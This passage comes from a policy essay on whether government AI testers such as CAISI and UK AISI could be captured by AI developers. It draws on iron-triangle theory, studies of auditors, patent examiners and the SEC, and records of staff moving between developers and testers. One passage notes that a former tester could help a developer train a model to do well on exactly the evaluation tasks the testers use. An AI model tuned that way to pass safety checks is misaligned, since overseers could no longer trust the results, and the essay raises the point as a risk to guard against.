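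The best evidence for political control comes from cases where the administration and a developer wanted different things. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after its launch, and asked OpenAI to hold back a release that Altman wanted to be wider. A government captured by the industry would be unlikely to do either. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, by August the government was also deciding which organisations got early access to both companies' models, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. The White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. RUSI uses "capture" for the reverse process, in which a government shapes what AI companies sell because each company has to negotiate with it alone.

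The halt to CAISI's reports fits this pattern reasonably well. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. A year earlier, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was expected to target the office, and Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credits its survival to industry support, pushback from Congress and the staff's technical skills. In 2026 the industry's support didn't save the public reports. The halt may even have been a loss for American developers, because both evaluations that Budd cited were of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor.

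But a developer can want a stronger CAISI without wanting it to publish more. A well-funded tester that reported only in private would suit developers, who would get expert help with their models' flaws and no bad publicity. So we can't tell from OpenAI's call for a stronger centre whether the company minded losing the reports.

### Companies that work through the executive

A company can also bypass the tester and lobby the White House or a cabinet member. Amazon did something like this when it took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, as Axios reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Bessent doesn't oversee AI testing, and Lutnick had named CAISI as the industry's main point of contact. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also builds its own models, so its motives are hard to guess, and its concerns may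 well have been justified. Axios doesn't say whether those concerns led to Lutnick's order against Anthropic.

The August framework contains a more interesting lead. Officials told companies that the government would review only certain types of model, according to four people cited in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. Three of them said these were the closed models. Meta and Nvidia, which both develop open models, were at the meeting, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

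This exemption looks odd on safety grounds, because a company can withdraw a closed model after release but can't recall published weights. But open models are some months behind the frontier, so the government may have wanted to spend its time on the most capable ones. Huang's visit doesn't prove that he asked for the exemption or that officials gave it to him. A draft of the framework from before the visit would show whether they had already decided on it.

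An earlier draft of the June order reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the final version gave it 30, which suits companies in a hurry to release. Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans around the end of April, and that the White House was considering a working group of technology executives and officials to design the oversight. It would be useful to know whether any of those executives asked for the shorter period.

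David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two of the main designers of the administration's AI policy, came from Silicon Valley. Officials with that background may favour the industry without being asked because they sincerely share its views, much as the officers and contractors Adams described came to share assumptions about weapons. But by June Sacks had stepped back from daily work on the policy and Krishnan was about to leave, so their views can't easily explain what happened later in the year.

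Control by the executive doesn't rule out an iron triangle, because one corner of Adams's triangle was the Pentagon, an executive department run by a presidential appointee. A friendly president can strengthen such an alliance, as Reagan did when he revived the B-1. But the stability that Adams described was missing in 2026. His contractors dealt with the same agencies and committees for many years, whereas CAISI had three heads between April and July. Bessent and Cairncross disagreed about the administration's response to AI, and Cairncross complained that the Treasury had become too involved. Legislators didn't play their usual part in a triangle either, since those who spoke up wanted to know why the reports had stopped.

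If a triangle forms, it may form around the NSA rather than CAISI, which buys nothing from the companies it tests. Mitchell notes that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April even though Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. RUSI argues that giving the government early access can help a developer win government business. An agency that bought a developer's models and also tested them in secret would have the kind of relationship with its suppliers that Adams described. It would also have power over them that CAISI lacks, because it could stop buying. So far, no one has documented such a relationship.

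### Who asked, and who gained

The most useful evidence would be a record of who asked for what, and when. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus, and the report never appears. If the developer complained to a White House aide, who then told CAISI to hold the report, the developer blocked it through the aide. If the aide was holding every report on biology that month, including some that developers wanted published, the cause was political. Emails, visitor logs and dated drafts could show which happened. The published accounts of 2026 rely heavily on anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to blame a rival.

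An aide might also hold back the report because he expects the developer to be angry, even though nobody at the company has spoken to him. That wouldn't be capture in the strict sense, because the industry did nothing to cause it. But the public would be just as badly informed, and an investigator who looked only for requests from the company would miss it.

Finding out who gained is easier, but it proves less. A halt to all public reports helps any developer with an embarrassing result, no matter who ordered the halt or why. Uneven gains would be stronger evidence. If the centre kept quiet about companies on good terms with the president while bad news about Anthropic kept coming out, that would suggest favouritism, and an investigator could ask whether the favoured companies had requested it.

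The British episode is a better test than most because the White House dropped its request. While the request stood, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic were just complying or welcomed an excuse to end the testing. UK AISI's later results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that OpenAI, at least, hadn't been looking for one.

A new president would provide a similar test for the American centre. Political control should pass to the new administration, whereas the contractors in Adams's study kept their influence under presidents of both parties. If the centre's findings stayed secret under a president with different advisers and no quarrel with Anthropic, capture would become a more likely explanation, although the security agencies might also have become used to withholding the results by then.

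## Whether dependence and job prospects bend a tester's findings

The documented events of 2026 don't show whether a tester writes a more lenient report because it needs access to the developer's next model. Finding out would require someone who needs nothing from the developer to test the same model again. Economists have made similar comparisons in other fields, where researchers can remeasure a factory's emissions or check what later happened to a patent.

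### Testers who need the party they test

The most thorough comparison comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all called the audits unreliable, despite safeguards that looked strict. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

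The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers chose the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and sent engineers unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year they also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

Engineers made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old system too. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put the plant within the legal limit. These false readings were often just within the limit, where they would attract little attention. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants then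 cut their emissions, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Government AI testers already have one part of the reform. A researcher at UK AISI earns the same salary whatever she finds, and no developer hires her to do the test. But nobody makes surprise visits to check her work, and the developer can refuse the test, whereas a Gujarati plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity. We can't learn from the experiment how much a guaranteed salary achieves without the checks, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues think the parts needed one another. Without the checks, for instance, a better-paid auditor could still have taken money on the side.

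The auditors' motive also applies only partly to testers. Auditors wanted to be hired again, and a reputation for leniency brought in clients. Testers want access, which brings them no money but which they need to do the job they joined to do. The Gujarat results can't show whether people soften their findings as readily for access as for a fee.

Bond ratings show a much milder bias. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors once paid for the grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared after S&P switched.

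S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Jiang and colleagues reported in the published version that ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had lower credit quality. This pattern would be hard to explain without the fees.

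Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors were its customers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that agencies paid by investors can also be biased towards their clients' positions, though less so when sophisticated investors are watching the rated company. A tester that stops depending on one funder therefore starts depending on another. AI testers depend on governments for their budgets, and the White House's handling of CAISI suggests that pressure from governments can be at least as strong.

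The ratings study is most useful to the AI debate as a guide to how large a bias to expect. Nobody could have spotted a bias of a fifth of a rating category by looking at a single bond, and Jiang and colleagues found it only because a second agency had rated the same bonds. CAISI and UK AISI examine some of the same models, but both need the same developers' consent. Matching findings would therefore offer little reassurance, as with agreement between Moody's and S&P after 1974, when issuers were paying both agencies.

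### Officials with a next job in view

Testers earn salaries rather than fees, so studies of salaried officials apply to them more closely. American patent examiners are a good case because many leave for better-paid work at the law firms that file applications for inventors. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at $160,000.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office distributes applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so an examiner can't favour a firm by picking out its best applications. Examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure, which adjusts for each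 examiner's overall generosity and each firm's usual success rate, amounts to 8.5 percentage points in an office that grants 63% of applications.

An examiner might simply have admired a firm's work and then applied to join it. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for signs of that and found several patterns that fit job-seeking better:

- Examiners were also lenient, by about 5 points, towards other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. They hadn't joined those firms but might well have wanted to.
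- The leniency was weaker in years when firms were hiring few examiners, such as 2009.
- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Those who stayed at the patent office did not.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

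*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why job prospects are harder to police than bribes. A bribe requires an agreement, which a whistleblower can report. An official who hopes for a job needs no such agreement and only has to notice what sort of people the firms hire.

A study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, found nearly the opposite. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Ambitious lawyers would have gone easy on defendants if those firms wanted people with friends at the SEC, but would have been tough if the firms wanted proof that they could win.

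The lawyers who left were generally tough. They won larger damages than their colleagues, though overall they were no more likely to refer a case for criminal prosecution or to charge the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. In the study by deHaan and colleagues, lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had won 28% more in damages in their earlier cases than lawyers who joined a firm at the median. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to name the chief executive.

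However, lawyers bound for these specialist firms were more lenient on some measures if they worked in Washington, where they were close to the agency's leadership, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts should matter most in those cases.

A larger limitation is that the study covers only cases in which the SEC sued, so it would miss a lawyer who dropped an investigation as a favour to a future employer's client. The researchers tried to address this by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop, and found no sign of extra leniency. *Revolving Elites*, by Cox and Thomas (2019), nevertheless describes research on departing SEC staff as inconclusive. When Robert Khuzami, a former enforcement chief, cited an academic study in defence of the revolving door, POGO replied in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that subtler effects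 might escape this kind of measurement.

The patent and SEC results can be reconciled because the researchers tested different things. DeHaan and colleagues mainly tested whether lawyers who left had been tougher than those who stayed, while Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether the same examiner was easier on one firm than on others. A capable official can be tough in general and still favor one company. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite studies that found a similar pattern among credit analysts, who gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, though one of the studies also found them more accurate overall.

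Supervision probably matters too. A patent examiner's supervisor mostly approves decisions with little scrutiny, whereas a lawsuit against a chief executive goes before a judge and is often reported in the newspapers. An AI evaluation is somewhere in between. A team carries it out and software records the scores, but few people outside the testing body see more than the final report.

The effect of job prospects on an AI tester could depend on the task. A young researcher who finds a way past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest model gives OpenAI a good reason to hire her, so the hope of a job there should make her look harder for flaws. The company also gains if she reports them privately. But a director usually decides whether to publish a conclusion that damages sales, and a director who hopes to join a developer may want a reputation for discretion. The same institute could therefore become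 better at finding flaws and more reluctant to publish them. Neither the patent study nor the SEC study tested for such a split.

Testers also have fewer potential employers than patent examiners do. A patent examiner who annoys one law firm can apply to hundreds of others. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a tester who wants to keep working with those models risks more of her job prospects by annoying any one of them. But a developer might still hire someone who had embarrassed its rival.

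### Shared outlook without a bargain

The legal scholar James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" for a form of influence that needs neither fees nor job offers. Officials sincerely come to see a problem as the industry sees it. Kwak developed the idea to help explain why American financial regulators trusted the banks so much before the 2008 crisis. Wei and colleagues list the three routes he identified: group identity, relationship networks and status.

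Suppose a tester finds that a model will help a novice grow a dangerous virus, but only after hours of coaxing. She must decide whether to call the risk serious or moderate. A friend at the developer tells her that no real attacker would be so patient. She may believe him because they trained together and she thinks of herself as the same sort of person, because she'll see him at dinner on Friday, or because he is one of the best researchers in the field. Any of these would be cultural capture, but it is extremely hard to prove because he may also be right. Cultural capture doesn't depend on money, so it applies to salaried testers at least as well as to fee-paid auditors.

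The people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that status and relationships both mattered in AI policy, and they raised status most often. One said that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as old and claimed that only "the builders" understood the technology. Relationships were an important channel for professional lobbyists, and one interviewee partly attributed an executive's influence on policy debates to a wide circle of contacts. Group identity seemed to matter less. It worked mostly through political party or, in Europe, through loyalty to local companies, and nobody suggested that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. But the interviews were mainly about policymakers, and testers are more likely to identify with developers because many of them used to work for one.

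One way to look for cultural capture is to check whom an agency doesn't hire. A writer for ProMarket did this for the SEC's enforcement staff. Private lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders do much the same work as the SEC, and officials have long called their lawsuits an "essential supplement" to its own. Yet none of the enforcement division's upper or middle managers in January 2020 had worked for a firm that brings these suits, and only five of the attorneys the writer identified in 2019 had relevant experience on that side. Nobody had banned these lawyers; most likely, the SEC's managers came from firms that defended companies, and they hired people like themselves. The pattern could also reflect who applied.

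Seniority may make this worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes research arguing that the movement of SEC division heads may expose regulators to cultural biases, and contrasts this with the effects at other agencies, which looked better. In a testing body, too, the most senior people have the most say over which dangers count.

The culture of AI developers fits this theory awkwardly, however. Bankers before 2008 mostly thought their products were safe, whereas many researchers at AI companies think theirs could be catastrophic, and some have resigned over it. A tester who left a developer for that reason may judge it more harshly than someone who never worked there. A shared outlook might therefore narrow the range of risks testers worry about more than it makes them complacent. People who spent years studying how a model might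 escape human control could take that danger very seriously and give little thought to, say, how chatbots affect lonely teenagers.

### Who has moved, and under what rules

The table lists the better-documented moves between developers and the testing bodies or the politicians and advisers around them.

| Person | Public role | Work for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of safety at the American institute from 2024 | OpenAI researcher, before |
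| Geoffrey Irving | Research leader at UK AISI | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, before |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer of UK AISI | OpenAI, before |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the American institute | Anthropic, after |
| Collin Burns | Director of CAISI for four days in April 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, before |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister until July 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic, after |
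| Matt Clifford | AI adviser to the prime minister, chair of a research agency | Lobbying role at Anthropic, while still chair |

The table lists prominent people, whose moves are easier to trace than a young engineer's, so it can't show how common such moves are. It does suggest that the testing bodies have hired people mainly for their technical skill, and that companies have recruited senior people partly for their knowledge of government.

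Kelly's move is the closest to those Tabakovic and Wollmann studied. She directed the American institute when it signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, left in February 2025, and then joined Anthropic. There is no public evidence that she favoured the company while in office. But one move isn't enough to detect a bias, because nobody knows what she would have done without the prospect of such a job.

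American rules cover moves in both directions between companies and government. A federal official who has just left a company normally stays out of specific matters involving it for a year, unless the agency allows an exception. Criminal law also forbids officials to work on matters in which they have a financial interest. This rule matters especially in AI, where a former employee may own shares worth far more than her government salary. But recusal is awkward for a small office. If the director came from one of the five developers with testing agreements, someone else would have to handle a fifth of the office's main relationships.

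The White House removed Burns rather than rely on such rules. Neither Fall nor Raman came from a developer. Axios reports that Raman was previously an engineering dean at Purdue University. So apart from Burns's four days, CAISI has had no head from a frontier developer since the Trump administration renamed it. That lowers the risk of cultural capture at the top, but it also means CAISI lacks the experience Burns would have brought.

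Senior officials who leave face a one-year "cooling off" period in which they can't personally appear before their old agency on behalf of a new employer, but POGO points out that they can still advise colleagues behind the scenes. This gap matters a great deal for AI testers. A developer already deals with CAISI every week, so it has little need for a former tester to contact the agency. Her knowledge of which tasks the testers use and what results would alarm them is more useful, because the company could train a model to do well on exactly those tasks. Confidentiality rules forbid her to pass on secrets, but she would still know them when advising the developer.

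Some advisers around the testers have also changed jobs. David Sacks, the investor who helped design Trump's AI policy, left the White House staff for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Axios. Trump has since commissioned that council to report on AI's risks, ABC News reports. In Congress, the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. An interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study said Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. Anthropic has added a policy official from Trump's first term to its board, the Washington Examiner reports, while expanding its lobbying in Washington.

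The British cases are better documented because an official committee used to publish its advice on former ministers' jobs. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) sets out the terms on which Sunak could become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. As prime minister he had announced the AI Safety Institute and been the driving force behind the Bletchley summit. But he had met Anthropic only once, at a round table in May 2023, apart from possible encounters at large events. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. Sunak said that Anthropic approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had set up.

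ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward, and worried more about access. For two years after leaving office, Sunak was not to lobby the British government for Anthropic, initiate contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids and contracts connected with the government. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this didn't conflict with his time as prime minister. Anthropic agreed to these terms in writing. Sunak left office in July 2024, so the two-year limits ended in July 2026. He is still banned from using privileged information, with no end date, and as a member of Parliament he remains under a separate ban on paid lobbying.

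Clifford's case is harder to defend because the two jobs overlap. He chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on cutting-edge research, much of it involving AI. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected in a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay at ARIA. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made beforehand, how it would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether ministers thought any conflict too serious for recusal to solve.

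Neither man ever tested a model for the government, so their jobs are not direct evidence about whether UK AISI's findings are honest. They matter for the part of the triangle that links developers to ministers, who decide what UK AISI may spend and whether it will ever have legal powers. Anthropic now employs two people who know from experience how a British prime minister makes such decisions. The rules on Sunak's appointment dealt with the resulting risk for two years. A rule for testers would instead have to cover what they know about the tests and whom they hope to work for next.

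### The skills argument, and the data that would test it

Nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model did so while working for a developer. A testing body that refused to hire such people would have to rely on the companies' documents for knowledge its own staff could have provided, and would be easier to fool. One interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study, from an American advocacy group, compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were outside the industry and had no wish to work in it after government.

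A long ban on joining developers would make working as a government tester much less attractive. UK AISI pays less than the companies do, and a researcher may accept the lower salary for three years if she can go back afterwards. DeHaan and colleagues note that if the SEC closed its revolving door, it would have to pay more or settle for weaker lawyers. Tabakovic and Wollmann, whose evidence of favouritism is the strongest, also decline to recommend a ban. The hope of a private job may make examiners work harder even as it biases them, and the two researchers can't tell from their data which effect is larger.

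This is a good argument for letting people move, but it doesn't show that their judgement is unaffected. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials who once fought cybercrime. The officials mixed real expertise with points that suited the company, and it was hard to separate the two. The staffer also thought that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. Whether that is capture or good advice depends on whether the regulation was a good idea.

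Developers' motives for hiring testers could change if the testing bodies gain legal powers. Emery and Faccio found that after a sizeable tightening (one standard deviation) of the rules that apply to them, companies appoint between 10.3% and 28.9% more former regulators. Today a developer has reason to hire a tester mainly for her technical skill. If CAISI could block a release, the developer would also want someone who knew how its officials make that decision.

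An economist who wanted to repeat the patent study on AI testers would soon run out of cases. Suppose, for illustration, that each evaluation ends in a verdict of acceptable or not acceptable, that 63% come out acceptable (the patent office's grant rate), and that testers favour their future employers by 8.5 points, as the examiners did. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need this many evaluations of future employers' models:

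(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.63 × 0.37 + 0.715 × 0.285) / 0.085² ≈ 474

She would need the same number for other developers, nearly 950 in all. CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026, and CEPA's count for UK AISI was just over 30 models. With 70 evaluations split evenly between the two groups, she could expect to find a bias only if it was more than 25 points. For many years, then, a failure to find bias in the statistics would be very little evidence that there was none.

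Testing bodies could collect more revealing data with little extra work. Each team member could record how serious they think a finding is before the team discusses it and before the developer sees it. After some of the team have left, an auditor could check whether those who joined that developer had given milder scores than colleagues who looked at the same evidence. Because they would all have judged the same model, differences in their scores couldn't be due to one model being safer than another. If managers assigned staff to models at random, testers also couldn't choose to work on a favourite company's models.

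The auditor would also need the dates of job applications and offers, and a record of any shares the tester held. Findings that became milder only after a developer's recruiter called would be much stronger evidence of bias than findings that had been mild all along. Directors mostly decide what to publish, so for them the auditor would compare staff drafts with the published reports, before and after talks about a job. GAO matched former Pentagon staff to the projects they had worked on in the 1980s, and it could do the same for CAISI without publishing anyone's name.

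## Whether anyone outside the alliance would defend the tester

GAO audits an agency mostly when Congress asks, and members tend to ask when somebody has complained. The iron-triangle argument rests on the assumptions that a small circle settles AI testing in private and that the public isn't organised, so hardly anyone will complain. If so, CAISI is the kind of agency Huntington described, one that leans on the industry because it lacks other supporters. But political scientists have disputed both assumptions since the 1970s, and the events of 2026 give some reason to doubt them in AI.

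### Heclo's open networks

In *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment*, Heclo (1978) called the idea of the iron triangle "not so much wrong as it is disastrously incomplete". Scholars had based it largely on farm, water and public-works programmes, where all the participants had money at stake and the same people stayed for years. By the 1970s the government was doing far more, and newer fields such as energy and welfare had attracted professors, activists and former officials whom the triangle model didn't include.

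Heclo called such a group an issue network. Its members know a policy problem well and know one another through it. They come and go, and many care more about the problem than about making money from it. As far as Heclo could tell, nobody is in control. One of his examples is President Carter's energy plan. Experts close to the conservation movement drafted it and largely bypassed the people who worried about the wider economy. This soon became clear, and last-minute amendments followed.

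AI testing has a network like this, which gives developers' former employees an audience they would not have in a closed triangle. On 13 October 2026, a House of Commons committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that led them to leave. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the members put that evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned UK AISI and senior officials.

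Outsiders also supply much of the evidence when American agencies ask for views on AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and more law. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone.

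But that finding only describes what people send to agencies. Earlier research cited in the study found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. A developer that deals with CAISI every week also has better ways to make its case than a public comment.

Heclo's argument is a good reason to doubt that a few people control the whole debate about AI testing. It is less useful for judging the testing itself, because a closed group can run a policy even when the network around it is open. For example, anyone can write an essay about CAISI, but only the participating companies may read the August framework. Heclo also distinguished a network, whose members share knowledge, from a coalition, whose members act together. People in a network may notice that CAISI's reports have stopped and argue about why, but that does not win CAISI any votes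 in a budget committee.

### Wilson on who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture was one of several possible outcomes. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he considered capture theory misguided and sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test it. In the resulting book, he explained the politics of a policy by asking whether its costs and its benefits each fall on a few people or on many.

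The older examples in the table come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford handout. The AI examples are illustrations.

| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's term | Older example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Few | Client politics | River and harbour works | Free private testing that helps developers fix flaws |
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes | Publishing every harsh result |
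| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications | Reviewing closed models but not open ones |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases | A large public programme of safety research |

Iron triangles belong to client politics, in which a few groups benefit and the public shares the cost. CAISI mostly fits that description today. Five developers get free expert attacks on their models, while CAISI's $10 million budget costs each American adult about four cents a year, too little to prompt complaints to a senator.

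But Gustavsson (1980) explains in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson was classifying changes in policy. One agency can therefore face different politics from one proposal to the next. If a senator proposed that CAISI publish all its findings, the developers would bear most of the burden and the public would get most of the benefit. Olson would expect the proposal to fail. Wilson thought such proposals could succeed if a skilled campaigner, whom he called a policy entrepreneur, made the public care and opposition embarrassing. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s.

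Clean air is a good test of the two theories. In 1970 the Senate passed the Clean Air Act by 73 votes to none. The political scientist Melnick discusses the argument that, by Olson's logic, clean air should have lost because a small number of companies pay for it.

Several people are trying to act as policy entrepreneurs on AI, including the whistleblowers who spoke to the Commons committee. But any success they have may not last, as the shippers found with the Interstate Commerce Commission.

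### How settled policy fields break up

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones accept that iron triangles exist and can last for decades. "Then they die," they write in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for a book on eight issues, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. They followed these issues across the twentieth century through press coverage, congressional records and other sources.

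Their explanation starts with how the public sees a technology. While people are enthusiastic about it, the industry and friendly officials can set up agencies and committees that suit them, and these long outlast the enthusiasm. Every technology has an attractive and an alarming side, but Baumgartner and Jones argue that public attention tends to settle on one at a time. When it switches, opponents find other committees, agencies and courts that take up the subject.

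Nuclear power is their main case. In 1955 Americans expected it to make electricity too cheap to meter. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw it. Two decades later the public thought nuclear power was dangerous. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

AI developers would be trying to build their triangle at a bad time, because governments set up the testing bodies in 2023 out of worry and the public has since become more hostile. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. These votes are better evidence of strong feeling than poll answers, since people had to turn out to cast them.

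However, those votes were about data centres. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the public's anger largely to data centres and the threat to jobs. Someone who voted against a data centre may never have heard of CAISI and may not care whether it publishes its reports.

The theory gives more reason for optimism about the number of places where opponents can fight. Baumgartner and Jones give the example of tobacco in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, where legal theories promoted by Mississippi's attorney general led to a national settlement that cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer that had won over CAISI would still have to deal with state legislatures, the British Parliament and the EU's AI Office. A federal law that overrode state AI laws would limit what state legislatures could do, so the dispute over such a law matters for capture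 too.

The theory is a poor guide to when an alliance will collapse. Nuclear power's supporters controlled their field for about twenty years. If an AI triangle lasted that long, its collapse would not help anyone harmed by a badly tested model in the meantime.

### What legislators get from the testers

The House and Senate appropriations committees decide how much money CAISI gets. The House committee's bill for fiscal 2027, *H.R. 8845* (2026), covers the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies. Harold Rogers of Kentucky reported it on 15 May. The House Science Committee handles the separate question of whether CAISI should have a statute.

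CAISI gives these members almost nothing to show voters at home, but NIST gives them a lot. For fiscal 2026 Congress directed $175 million to a NIST programme that runs advice centres for manufacturers around the country. Federal Budget IQ reports that at least 85% of the money had to go directly to the centres, and that NIST couldn't reduce the number of active ones. The NIST budget also paid for named building projects. Strategic Partnerships lists a research and training centre at Hood College and an equipment centre at Kansas State University among them. These centres and building projects are fairly similar to the defence jobs in Adams's account.

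Congress used different wording for AI. It told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, so CAISI had a maximum but no guaranteed minimum. The manufacturing centres received more than seventeen times as much as CAISI, plus a guarantee against closures.

Members of Congress do defend NIST. When the administration asked for a $325 million cut for fiscal 2026, a House subcommittee voted instead to raise the agency's budget by nearly $123 million, according to MeriTalk. But a member can defend NIST to protect its manufacturing centres without paying any attention to AI testing.

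Developers' data centres were supposed to bring jobs to members' districts, but by 2026 they had become a political liability. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her Republican opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. Senators whose states built bombers in the 1970s did not face this kind of attack over the work.

Congress also buys from developers. House records show that 88% of its visible AI spending goes to ChatGPT, and that Democrats, the louder sceptics of AI, have spent the most (Stan, 2026, *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT*). Using a product doesn't seem to have made them protective of its maker. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in demanding that OpenAI and Anthropic release more information about recent security lapses. Both companies replied, and Casar told them that their answers fell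 short (Casar, 2026, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*).

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress oversees agencies by responding when outsiders raise an alarm, much as a fire department does, rather than by patrolling for problems. This worked to some extent when CAISI's public reports stopped, since Senator Budd wrote his letter after the press reported the halt. It would work much less well if CAISI softened a report, because outsiders would see that a report had been published and have no reason to raise an alarm.

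In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee followed its October hearing with a long-term inquiry into AI safety. It has set no end date and plans to return to questions that ministers or companies leave unanswered. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over safety rules and criticised the government for not having decided how or when to act. The committee has no budget to trade for favours, so it is unlikely to become part of an iron triangle. It can also embarrass a minister or a developer, which makes it a fairly good outside critic.

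### Campaign money on opposing sides

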